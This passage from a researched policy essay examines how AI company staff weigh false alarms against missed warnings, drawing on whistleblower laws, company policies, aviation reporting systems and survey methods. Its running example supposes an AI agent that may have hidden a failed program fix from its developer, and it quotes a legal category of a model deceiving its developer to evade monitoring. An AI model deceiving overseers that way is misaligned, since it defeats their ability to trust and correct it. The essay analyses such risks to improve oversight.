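Students trusted the program least and made the worst decisions when it raised the most false alarms. But cutting false alarms from 29 to 8 hardly improved trust and didn't improve decisions, because the program now missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Telling students the chance of frost along with the advice helped more than a moderate cut in false alarms.

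The weather service faces the same trade-off. Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 it has tried harder to avoid false alarms, and has also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice of them. Simmons and Sutter concluded that it couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. If they are right, a warning system that is wrong about three times in four may be close to the best available. Staff who report anything with at least a 5% chance of being real are wrong about as often. But sheltering from a tornado usually takes minutes, while responding to one of the researcher's reports takes most of a week, so the researcher's colleagues may lose patience sooner than the public does.

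Hospital doctors have to respond to calls in person, often many times a night. *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* (Rihari-Thomas, DiGiacomo and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 34 doctors and nurses at an Australian hospital whose response system received 250 to 400 calls a month. One junior doctor described climbing several flights of stairs only to be sent away again, and thinking on the way to the next call, "I shouldn't rush this". This is one person's recollection, so it can't show how often doctors arrive late, but it describes the loss of urgency that people worry false alarms will cause.

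Some doctors at that hospital went further and changed patients' danger limits so that nurses would stop calling. Changing the limits can be sensible for a patient whose normal pulse is unusually fast. But nurses said that junior doctors sometimes did it without authority, and that doctors set some limits at unsafe levels without properly examining the patient. Criticizing the nurses for needless calls would have been pointless, because the hospital's rules required them to call whenever a reading crossed a limit.

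### Different kinds of false alarm

The people who respond lose time to every false alarm, but the other harms depend on why someone raised it.

| Kind of false alarm | Example | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The researcher rules out the obvious causes, reports the gap and is wrong | Colleagues lose a week, though the company learns of a logging fault |
| Careless | She doesn't look at the disk records, which would have explained the gap | Colleagues lose a week for nothing and trust her less next time |
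| Defensive | An engineer reports every gap so that nobody can blame him later | Strong warnings get lost among weak ones |
| Automated | Someone has a program file reports that nobody has read | Reports arrive faster than anyone can check them |
| Malicious | An employee accuses a rival of deleting the log, knowing it isn't true | An innocent person comes under suspicion |

Many people make some of these distinctions. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give. A false report can harm an innocent person even when it isn't malicious. Takáts mentions a widely publicized case in which Bob Dole, a former US presidential candidate, was falsely reported for money laundering.

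A few people can account for most of a large volume of reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for useful tips about fraud, received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The commission can deal with two known senders without making it harder for everyone else to report.

Automated reports are harder to contain because anyone can produce them. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving a flood of poor ones, many written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had described a real flaw. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a similar surge in banks' reports. Automated reports cause trouble when they take seconds to send and hours to check,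 though a program whose reports were mostly right would be very welcome.

The employees who made false accusations in the Hamburg experiment knew they were false, so a penalty for lying could have deterred them without affecting anyone who was honestly unsure.

### Who should pay, and how much

Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. That makes sense for banks because they also face large fines for missing a crime, and the fee offsets some of the pressure to report. The researcher faces no fine for keeping quiet, so a fee on every report could cancel the little she gains from a correct warning. She would then stay silent however sure she was.

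The shepherd's case also suggests that any charge for raising an alarm should be well below the full cost of responding, because most of the benefit of a correct warning goes to other people. This applies even more to the researcher, who would be protecting strangers. She already risks her colleagues' good opinion, and that may well be a larger penalty than she should face. An extra penalty makes sense only for people who lose almost nothing by sending another report, such as someone who uses a program to write hundreds of them. Limiting how many unread reports one person can have waiting would stop that without affecting the researcher.

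The most useful way to limit false alarms from honest employees is to require a few minutes of work before they report. If the researcher has to check whether the disk was full that night, she loses ten minutes and may save her colleagues a week. The check also improves her evidence, which a fine would not. The work has to be short, though, because a form that takes all afternoon would discourage reports from the people who are least sure.

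Deliberate lies deserve a heavy penalty, but only if investigators can reliably recognize them. If two of 100 false reports were lies and investigators mistook one honest reporter in twenty for a liar, they would punish about five honest people along with the two liars, and everyone else would see that they could be punished for an honest mistake.

Carelessness is harder to judge, because the cause of a false alarm can look obvious afterwards even if two people took a week to find it. The manager who lost those two people for a week should not decide whether the researcher who raised the alarm should have known better. The company should ask what she could easily have checked at the time, and ask this just as often when a warning turns out to be right. If it criticizes hasty reports only when they are mistaken, staff will reasonably conclude that it is criticizing them for being wrong rather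 than for being hasty.

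## Legal and company rules that protect an honest mistake

Several laws and company policies protect people who report a mistaken concern, as long as they had good reason for it at the time. Lawyers call this the reasonable-belief standard. An employer can't lawfully fire someone for an honest false alarm that meets this standard, but can fire someone who lied. Many of the rules, however, require a specific belief that AI company staff seldom hold when their warning is early and uncertain.

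### How the standard works

To be protected, a whistleblower must have actually believed what she reported, and her belief must have been reasonable. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) counts a belief as reasonable if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have shared it in the same circumstances. A court would therefore compare a virus expert with other virus experts and judge her by what she knew at the time, not what investigators discovered later.

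Suppose a biologist at a large Californian AI developer tests whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Earlier models answered about 15 of her 50 hardest questions correctly, but this one answers 46. She repeats the test, gets the same result and tells her manager that the model gives expert help with biological weapons. He plans to release the model anyway, so she tells the state Attorney General, and the company postpones the launch. Two weeks later, an engineer finds that someone had left the answers in a folder the model could search. The company fires her after a new test without the folder, in which the model answers only 16 questions correctly.

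She could sue under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, and being wrong would not by itself defeat her claim. She would need to show that she honestly believed in the danger, which she could probably do with her messages from that week, and that her belief was reasonable. In her favor, the jump from 15 to 46 was striking and she had repeated the test. But if a colleague had told her about the folder that morning and she hadn't looked, her belief might have been unreasonable, even if it was honest.

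Her belief must also concern something the law covers. According to its text on FindLaw, SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk and reports that the company has broken SB 53's own rules. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, so raising a worry with any other coworker might not be protected.

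She must then show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, though it needn't have been the main reason. If she succeeds, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. It might be able to prove this if it closed her whole department that week. If its only complaint is that the false alarm showed poor judgment, it will probably fail, because it would have had no such complaint without the report. The burden of proof shifts only on the question of why the company fired her, so she would presumably still have to convince the court that her belief was reasonable.

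The researcher with the gap in her log would have a harder time, because she thinks the agent probably did nothing wrong and so wouldn't believe her own report if she said it deceived the company. It would be safer and more accurate to report what she does believe, that there is perhaps a one in ten chance of deception and that nobody has checked. That estimate was fair even if the cause turns out to be a full disk. But SB 53 doesn't define "substantial" as a percentage, and a court might decide that one in ten isn't enough.

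### Protecting only people who turn out to be right

Some laws have required more than a reasonable belief. Until 2022, New York's general whistleblower law protected private-sector employees only if their employer had actually broken the law. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court rejected a claim from a laboratory employee who reasonably believed his employer had broken the law but couldn't prove it. The biologist would lose under a rule like that, however carefully she had tested the model.

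We can estimate how much the difference matters by returning to the scientist who reports misconduct. She gained 10 points of standing if she was right and lost 10 if she was wrong. Losing another 4 to retaliation either way cut the hit rate from 32% to about 19%. A law against retaliation would raise the hit rate to 26% if it protected only people who proved to be right, and back to 32% if it also protected honest mistakes.

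The stricter rule does discourage liars, as it did in the Hamburg experiment, but the reasonable-belief standard doesn't protect them either.

### California, Washington and Brussels

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of the law, though she can be wrong about the violation (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, describes a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little trickery, the model gives extremely effective help with making bioweapons. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who tells the government, even if she is right about the danger.

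SB 53 partly fills this gap by creating new duties for AI companies. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reasonably suspects a breach of these duties can now report it under section 1102.5.

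SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers that break no law, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and courts may have to decide. An engineer who finds a danger outside her usual work may therefore be wrong about whether the law protects her, as well as about the danger. SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from the bill among its changes.

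The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act also uses a reasonable-belief standard and would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Its test for a "substantial and specific" danger doesn't set a number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have interpreted similar wording for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

However, the bill refers to a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to such a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to remove those words, because an employee might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. An employer could also defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. Read literally, the wording might not protect someone telling her manager about a danger for the first time, since the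 company hasn't yet had a chance to respond.

Senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither the original proposal nor the amendment had become law by the start of December.

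The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states carry out through their own laws, addresses honest mistakes most explicitly. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, and its preamble confirms that they remain protected if they were wrong because of an honest mistake. People who knowingly report false information can face penalties. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for a justified reason other than the report.

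Since August 2026, the Directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. A reasonable suspicion is enough for a breach that has already happened, but a future breach must be very likely. The report must concern a breach of EU law, so danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored a grave danger might well be in breach. OpenAI tells its EU staff that it also protects good-faith reports when the law is unclear, which would help someone who was right about the facts but wrong about the law.

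The table shows how these rules might apply to the biologist's false alarm and to the researcher's one-in-ten suspicion. Courts have not yet settled cases like these.

| Rule | What the reporter needs good grounds to believe | The biologist | The researcher with the gap in her log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 (in force) | The employer broke a law or regulation | Only if she suspected a violation | Probably not, since she suspects the agent rather than the company |
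| SB 53 (in force) | There is a catastrophic danger, or the company broke SB 53 | Probably | Doubtful, since she can't easily link the gap to a catastrophe |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | The company broke federal law or failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Probably, since her manager planned to release the model anyway | Doubtful, since the company hasn't had a chance to respond |
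| EU Whistleblower Directive (in force) | Her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law | Probably, if releasing such a model would breach the AI Act | Doubtful, for the same reason as under section 1102.5 |

### Guessing how bad it could get

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

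A reporter doesn't have to be right about the number of victims, but she needs reasonable grounds for expecting that many. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify. A danger almost certain to kill 40 people also falls short, though a small but material chance of killing 1,000 may be enough. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they happened in separate incidents. LawAI contrasts this with New York's current law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

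The biologist can easily meet this threshold because a biological weapon could clearly kill more than 50 people. The researcher only knows that an agent may have hidden its failure to fix a program. She can reasonably worry about what a deceptive agent might do in a more important job, but she can't sensibly estimate how many people it would hurt. Even if she is right that the agent deceived the company, her employer could argue in court that she had no grounds for expecting a disaster of that size.

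A severity threshold can therefore undo much of the benefit of forgiving mistakes. In the numerical example, suppose an employee thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court would consider the danger large enough. Her average loss from retaliation is then 2 points instead of 4 or zero, whether her warning is right or wrong. K is 1.5, and staff report 25% of real problems, slightly fewer than under the rule that protects only people who turn out to be right.

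The threshold also gives staff a reason to exaggerate. If a modest report has no protection, the researcher might describe how a deceptive agent could one day kill people. If the cause turns out to be a full disk, her colleagues will remember that she talked about mass deaths, and she will lose more standing than if she had asked someone to check the log.

She might instead try the rule about critical safety incidents. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that these include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. That sounds like what she fears the agent did. If the company knew about it and failed to tell the state within 15 days, any employee could report the violation. But the deception only counts if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", so she would again have to guess how bad things could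 get.

Lawmakers have reasons to limit what the law protects. LawAI warns that a very broad law could let companies obtain competitors' secrets by hiring their staff, and that public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could help people copy those capabilities. A narrower law would also give officials fewer reports to check. But a severity threshold is a poor way to reduce false alarms, because it excludes well-supported reports of moderate dangers and protects flimsier reports of enormous ones. A law could address secrecy more directly by protecting only confidential reports to managers and the government.

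### What companies promise

OpenAI's policy requires much less of a reporter than SB 53 does. She only needs a reasonable belief that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", with no minimum number of victims. The researcher could meet this standard even though she thinks the cause is probably harmless, because a one-in-ten chance of deception is a good reason to look further.

OpenAI's policy doesn't protect people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. It's unclear whether it protects someone who honestly believes a concern but was careless about checking it, since her belief may be neither reasonable nor knowingly false. The October 2024 version explicitly protected good-faith concerns that later proved "unsubstantiated". The main text of the January 2026 version leaves out that assurance. A belief can be reasonable and still be wrong, so honest mistakes probably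 remain protected, but a nervous employee would find the earlier wording more reassuring.

When someone escalates an AI safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The company doesn't treat this as a formal investigation. The review can end without anyone deciding whether the concern was correct, which may suit someone who is unsure but may also leave her without credit for a correct warning.

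Four companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they protect good-faith reports, but they differ in which reports they cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies included credible safety concerns that might not involve a violation of any specific policy. xAI listed only violations of laws and regulations. An xAI employee who correctly warns of a danger that breaks no law or regulation might therefore lack the protection given to a colleague who mistakenly reports a violation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the public part of Anthropic's rules, which covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

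The institute also asked which forms of retaliation the policies explicitly prohibit. OpenAI answered that its ban on retaliation covers negative performance reviews, while xAI selected "none of the above". OpenAI's answer seems to conflict with its exception for honest feedback, which a manager could use to justify a poor review after a false alarm.

Staff may also be unable to enforce these promises. The promises may be the researcher's best protection on paper, but AIWI warns that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless they explicitly say so. She may therefore find them harder to enforce in court than her other protections.

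SB 53 has a similar mismatch. It requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger, but it protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who properly uses the channel on a weak hunch has no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes her.

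A mistake about confidentiality can also hurt people who report outside the company. OpenAI (2026) still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Federal law gives immunity to someone who confidentially reveals a trade secret to the government or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. If the biologist sent her test results to the Attorney General to warn of a danger that broke no law, she might not have that immunity.

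### What a court can't restore

Ganz and Koch want AI whistleblower laws to prohibit withheld promotions and loss of status, and the EU Directive already lists withheld promotions, negative assessments and ostracism as retaliation. Even when a law prohibits these, they are harder to prove than a dismissal, which happens on a particular date and leaves records that a court can examine.

Suppose six researchers are competing for two promotions, each with a one in three chance, and raising a false alarm cuts one researcher's chance to one in six. If she isn't promoted, she probably can't show that she would have been without the false alarm, because four of the six candidates would have missed out anyway. She would have even less to show a court if colleagues stopped asking for her opinion. They may not have made any employment decision, and a judge can't order them to trust her again.

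Raising concerns is part of safety staff's job, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may therefore argue that a tester was "merely doing her job" rather than whistleblowing. They want laws to cover warnings that people give as part of their ordinary duties. They also recommend treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. That would help people who can't prove a manager's motive. But a tester who raises concerns every month would always be within 90 days of a report, so her employer would have to justify disciplining her even for something unrelated.

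Money can make up for a lost job better than for a damaged reputation, but how well it does so depends on what a court counts as pay. The federal bill would award an employee double her lost pay, but courts haven't settled whether lost pay includes shares she hasn't fully earned. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court doubled only the non-equity part, an engineer would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, or about what she had lost. California's labor commissioner can also fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, but that would hardly deter a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, for which a lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat.

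In the numerical example, even a law that prevented all retaliation would leave about two thirds of real problems unreported, because an employee who raised a false alarm would still lose 10 points of standing. For 85% of real problems to be reported, that loss would have to fall to half a point, which only her colleagues and managers could bring about.

### Do these laws lead to more warnings?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there seem to be no published figures on whether it has led AI company staff to report more. Evidence from other fields is often less relevant than it looks. Ganz and Koch argue for whistleblower protections by noting that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures are a good reason to value whistleblowers, but they don't show how many spoke up because a law protected them.

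The Hamburg experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, since employees there reported more real cheating when they were safe from being fired. But they could be certain of their protection, and real employees often can't. Gitau and colleagues describe what happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of publicly traded US companies who reported fraud. Two senators who had written the whistleblower provision objected that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had been dismissed because the Department of Labor read the law narrowly, often excluding people who worked for a private subsidiary. Congress didn't close that gap until 2010, which was too late for people who had already relied on the law.

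A new law might also encourage employees to speak up by making them aware of their rights. LawAI suggests that news of a clear AI statute could lead employees to come forward even if an older law already protected them. SB 53 may have some of this effect, because it requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or once a year in writing. Nobody seems to have tested this at AI companies.

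Staff may still keep quiet if they expect no response. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that doesn't break the law. Protecting the person who reports doesn't make anyone more likely to act on the report, as in the model of British hospitals.

From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized information each year about reports from covered employees. A rise in reports could mean that more staff are speaking up or that there is more dangerous behavior to report. The figures would be more useful if they also showed how many reports investigators had confirmed and how many they had never checked.

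## Reporting systems that make it safe to be wrong

A law can stop a company from dismissing the researcher over a false alarm, but two colleagues will still remember who took a week of their time. A reporting system can reduce that part of the penalty by keeping her name from them, cutting the time they lose to a mistake from a week to an hour, or not leaving the decision to report up to her. Aviation regulators have the longest experience with such systems.

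### Why pilots tell NASA about their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

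The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about near misses like that one. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, so it asked NASA, which does neither, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot reporting to NASA fills in a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details, which analysts can use to ask her questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to her as proof that she reported. They keep no copy of the strip and delete anything in the report that could identify her. The FAA has promised not to ask who she is. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

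The stamped strip helps her if the FAA learns of her mistake another way, such as from a controller. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her license if she sent her report within 10 days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation on her record for five years. Crimes, accidents and signs of incompetence don't qualify, and NASA passes on reports about crimes and accidents with the names attached. What counts as inadvertent can be disputed. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which the US transportation safety board upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the penalty wasn't waived.

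This waiver helps people who report their own mistakes, like the nurse who gave the wrong dose. But the system also helps people who raise false alarms, because NASA doesn't verify or validate the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. If a mechanic reports a harmless crack, the agency never rules that she was wrong.

The waiver also shows how a company could change the penalty ratio without judging anyone's accuracy. The engineer in the earlier example loses 10 points of standing for a false alarm and gains 2 for a hit, so K is 5. If every report earned her 4 extra points, right or wrong, she would lose 6 for a false alarm and gain 6 for a hit. K would fall to 1, and the hit rate in the example of 2,000 suspicious signs would rise from 10% to 32%. But if every report earned her more than 10 extra points, she would gain standing even by reporting things she knew to be harmless.

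NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and sent out 36 safety alerts, about one for every 250 reports. That ratio is workable because an analyst has to read each report but nobody has to investigate it. An AI company deciding whether to release a model next week needs an answer about that model, so it can't just file a researcher's report and look for patterns later.

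The large number of reports doesn't measure how often the system succeeds. Nobody knows how many incidents pilots don't report, and NASA acknowledges that the accidents its system has prevented are "unknowable".

### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark shows the effect of confidentiality more clearly, because officials there broke it and then restored it. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a talk by one of the regulator's directors. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes reports dropping sharply or stopping elsewhere when courts threaten to expose the people who contribute to a confidential system.

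In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers weren't reporting incidents. Parliament unanimously changed the law the following year. Controllers, pilots and mechanics now have to report safety incidents, and can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody can prosecute or discipline them based on a report they file within 72 hours, and anyone who leaks the identity of a person who filed a report commits an offense.

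Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of its new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. That is a 65-fold increase, but most of it came from kinds of incident that controllers hadn't previously reported. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come too close, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. That roughly threefold increase is a fairer measure of how much the old system had been missing.

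Pilots' reports increased by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The increase may partly be a recovery from an earlier drop. If pilots were still filing half as many reports when the law changed as they had in 1996, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only seven eighths of the 1996 level.

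The law also changed three things at once, so we can't use the figures to separate the effect of the promise not to punish from the effects of secrecy and the new duty to report. The drop after 1997 suggests that secrecy mattered a lot. The duty probably mattered too, because a controller who has to report can't look foolish for choosing to. Commands worked for the same reason in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment.

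The regulator did keep receiving reports, averaging 308 a month over more than five years. In 2002 it began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Reports of them in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006. The early rise may well have come from better reporting, and the later fall was probably a real improvement, though the numbers alone can't prove either.

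Danish immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, the controllers' employer may also retrain reporters or even withdraw their certification if a report reveals a lack of competence. The employer doesn't intend this as a punishment, but a controller who can no longer work may still feel punished.

Someone also has to decide which mistakes were negligent, and hindsight makes that hard. GAIN recommends the "substitution test", part of the psychologist James Reason's procedure for deciding whether someone is to blame. The people judging a mistake ask colleagues with similar training whether they would have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. If they probably wouldn't have, the person who made the mistake is not to blame. An AI company could use the same test on a false alarm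 that looks careless once everyone knows the cause was a full disk.

### Confidential or anonymous

In Danish air traffic control, the supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators know who wrote it and can interview that person, but they normally can't tell management who it was. Confidential reporting like this suits a small staff better than anonymous reporting, because an anonymous note about a gap in one log is hard to follow up, and colleagues can often guess who sent it.

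Confidential reporting helps less when colleagues can guess who reported. When the researcher gave other people's interests one hundredth of the weight of her own and reported under her own name, K was about 0.9 and her hit rate was 34%. Suppose she reports to a confidential investigator instead and loses 1 point for the time it takes. Her standing no longer depends on the outcome, so her concern for others determines whether she reports. K falls to about 0.17 and her hit rate rises to 66%. But if her colleagues know that one of three people must have reported, and have a one in three chance of picking her, K is 0.5 and her hit rate is only 45%.

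The investigator therefore has to hide that there was a report, as well as who made it. If two colleagues are suddenly told to examine last night's log, they can work out that someone who read it complained. A company could have investigators examine a few randomly chosen logs every week, so that an inspection doesn't imply a report.

Confidentiality doesn't address the feeling that reporting is pointless, and the Danish system dealt with that separately. Air traffic control set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who respond when a report arrives and again when they finish analyzing it. Controllers also get a safety newsletter four times a year. GAIN warns that without useful feedback, staff will see reporting as "paper-pushing".

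### Answers that incriminate nobody

Before it tries to change anything, a company may want to know how many concerns its staff are keeping to themselves. An ordinary survey won't show this if staff are afraid to answer honestly. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a possible solution with 2,245 workers at two clothing factories in Bangladesh.

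Interviewers phoned the workers and asked whether their supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. For some workers, the survey software recorded every "yes" as "yes" and automatically changed one in five answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this beforehand. If the answers ever leaked, a worker whose record showed "yes" could say that the software had entered it.

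The researchers can still recover the true rate. Suppose 1,000 workers answer and the computer records 264 of them as "yes". If a share r really said yes, the recorded share is r plus one fifth of everyone else:

0.264 = r + 0.2 × (1 − r)

Rearranging gives r = (0.264 − 0.2)/0.8, which is 0.08. So 80 people said yes, and the computer switched the answers of 184 of the 920 who said no. Any single "yes" in the file has only a 30% chance of being the person's real answer.

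When interviewers asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harm and 1.8% sexual harassment. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* says these figures rose by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points when some answers were switched, so reports of physical harm and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. Given the standard errors, the rise for physical harm could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to about 8. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the names of the worker's team and supervisor had a clear effect.

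An older method has respondents roll a die and answer "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands on, for example, a one or a two. But a frightened person can ignore the die and answer "no". Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that when employees fear retaliation, the die method is in theory no better than asking directly. Letting the computer switch the answers removes this temptation, but respondents have to trust whoever runs the computer.

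The harassed workers knew what had happened to them, so the experiment measured fear of retaliation rather than fear of being wrong, but the method should work for either. An AI company could ask, "In the past six months, have you seen a possible sign of dangerous AI behavior and not reported it?" A second question, with its own switched answers, could ask whether the person would have reported the sign if guaranteed that everyone would forgive a mistake. People may misjudge what they would have done, but the company would have a first estimate of how much of its underreporting comes from fear of being wrong.

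With a small staff, the switching can make the estimate nearly useless. Suppose a safety team has 50 people, four of whom have kept something quiet. If the computer switches each "no" with a one in five chance, the estimate will typically be off by about three people. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing in advance how many answers the computer would set to "yes". If it does this for exactly 10 of the 50, the typical error falls to about one person. But fixing the number also weakens the protection. If a leaked file shows 13 people recorded as "yes" and everyone knows the computer set at most 10 of those answers, at least three people must have answered "yes" themselves.

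A company couldn't act on a single recorded "yes" either, since it wouldn't know whether that answer was real. The method might also become less effective over time. In a later presentation of the experiment, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) warn that managers could retaliate more harshly and workers could start to accuse innocent supervisors. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a larger trial, with a target of 5,377 workers, that compares different switching rates but has no published results yet.

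### Waiting for a second report

A reporting system can also protect a nervous reporter by making sure she isn't the only one complaining. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose that a victim of harassment could leave her complaint with a trusted third party, who passes it on only if someone else complains about the same person. She doesn't know whether hers is the first complaint or the one that triggers the release. Neither person knows about the other's complaint, so it is hard to accuse the second of copying the first. Marginal Revolution's *Conditional assurance contracts for reporting sexual assault* (2014) describes Callisto, an online system based on this idea that a non-profit was then building for American colleges.

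When warnings are uncertain, a match is also evidence that the problem is real. Suppose 5% of suspicious signs point to a real problem, and two testers who saw different signs from the same model each put the chance of one at 10%. If their evidence is independent, the chance given both signs is about 19%. Each tester might not have reported alone, but their two reports together make a much stronger case for checking. If they both read the same log, the second report adds little.

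But an escrow can also lose warnings. Suppose each person who sees a warning sign has a 10% chance of reporting it directly, but a 40% chance of depositing a report if the company offers only an escrow.

| People who saw the sign | Chance that a direct report arrives | Chance that the escrow releases a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 34% | 52% |

With only one or two witnesses, the company hears more reports without the escrow, even though people are four times as willing to report through it. On teams in the Bangladeshi factories where at least one worker reported a given kind of harassment, the chance that a second did was between 8% and 17%, so a rule that waited for two complaints would have missed most cases.

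Ayres and Unkovic would let people withdraw a complaint from escrow and pursue it alone. The researcher would need that option, because her model is due for release in eight days and a match may take three months. Shortly before a model's release, the people running an escrow for AI testing should ask everyone who has deposited a complaint about it whether they want to go ahead without a match. They would also need a rule for what counts as a match. Two complaints about the same professor belong together, but a missing check and a strange network request might not be signs of the same fault.

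### Deciding in advance how many mistakes to expect

Trauma doctors openly accept false alarms. An ambulance crew has minutes to decide whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma team, and if they wait until they are sure, some patients will die. The American College of Surgeons has long advised hospitals to tolerate overtriage (needless use of the trauma team or center) of around 25% to 35% to keep undertriage (the share of severely injured patients who don't get that care) to about 5%. Hospitals calculate the two rates slightly differently, but the principle is that some needless alerts are a sign that the system is working.

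If a company announces that it expects four out of five concerns to be mistaken, a manager can hardly treat one false alarm as evidence that the person who raised it has poor judgment. The stated rate also gives managers a reason to worry when nearly every report turns out to be right.

AI companies can't use the surgeons' numbers, though. In the example with 2,000 suspicious signs, staff who wanted to catch 95% of the real problems would have to send in about 780 reports, and 88% of those would be false alarms. To get that down to 35% and still catch 95% of the problems, they would need much better evidence, with a d' of about 3.6 instead of 2. If a company demanded both a low false alarm rate and few misses, staff with ordinary evidence couldn't deliver both. They would probably meet the false alarm target, which managers can see, by keeping quiet.

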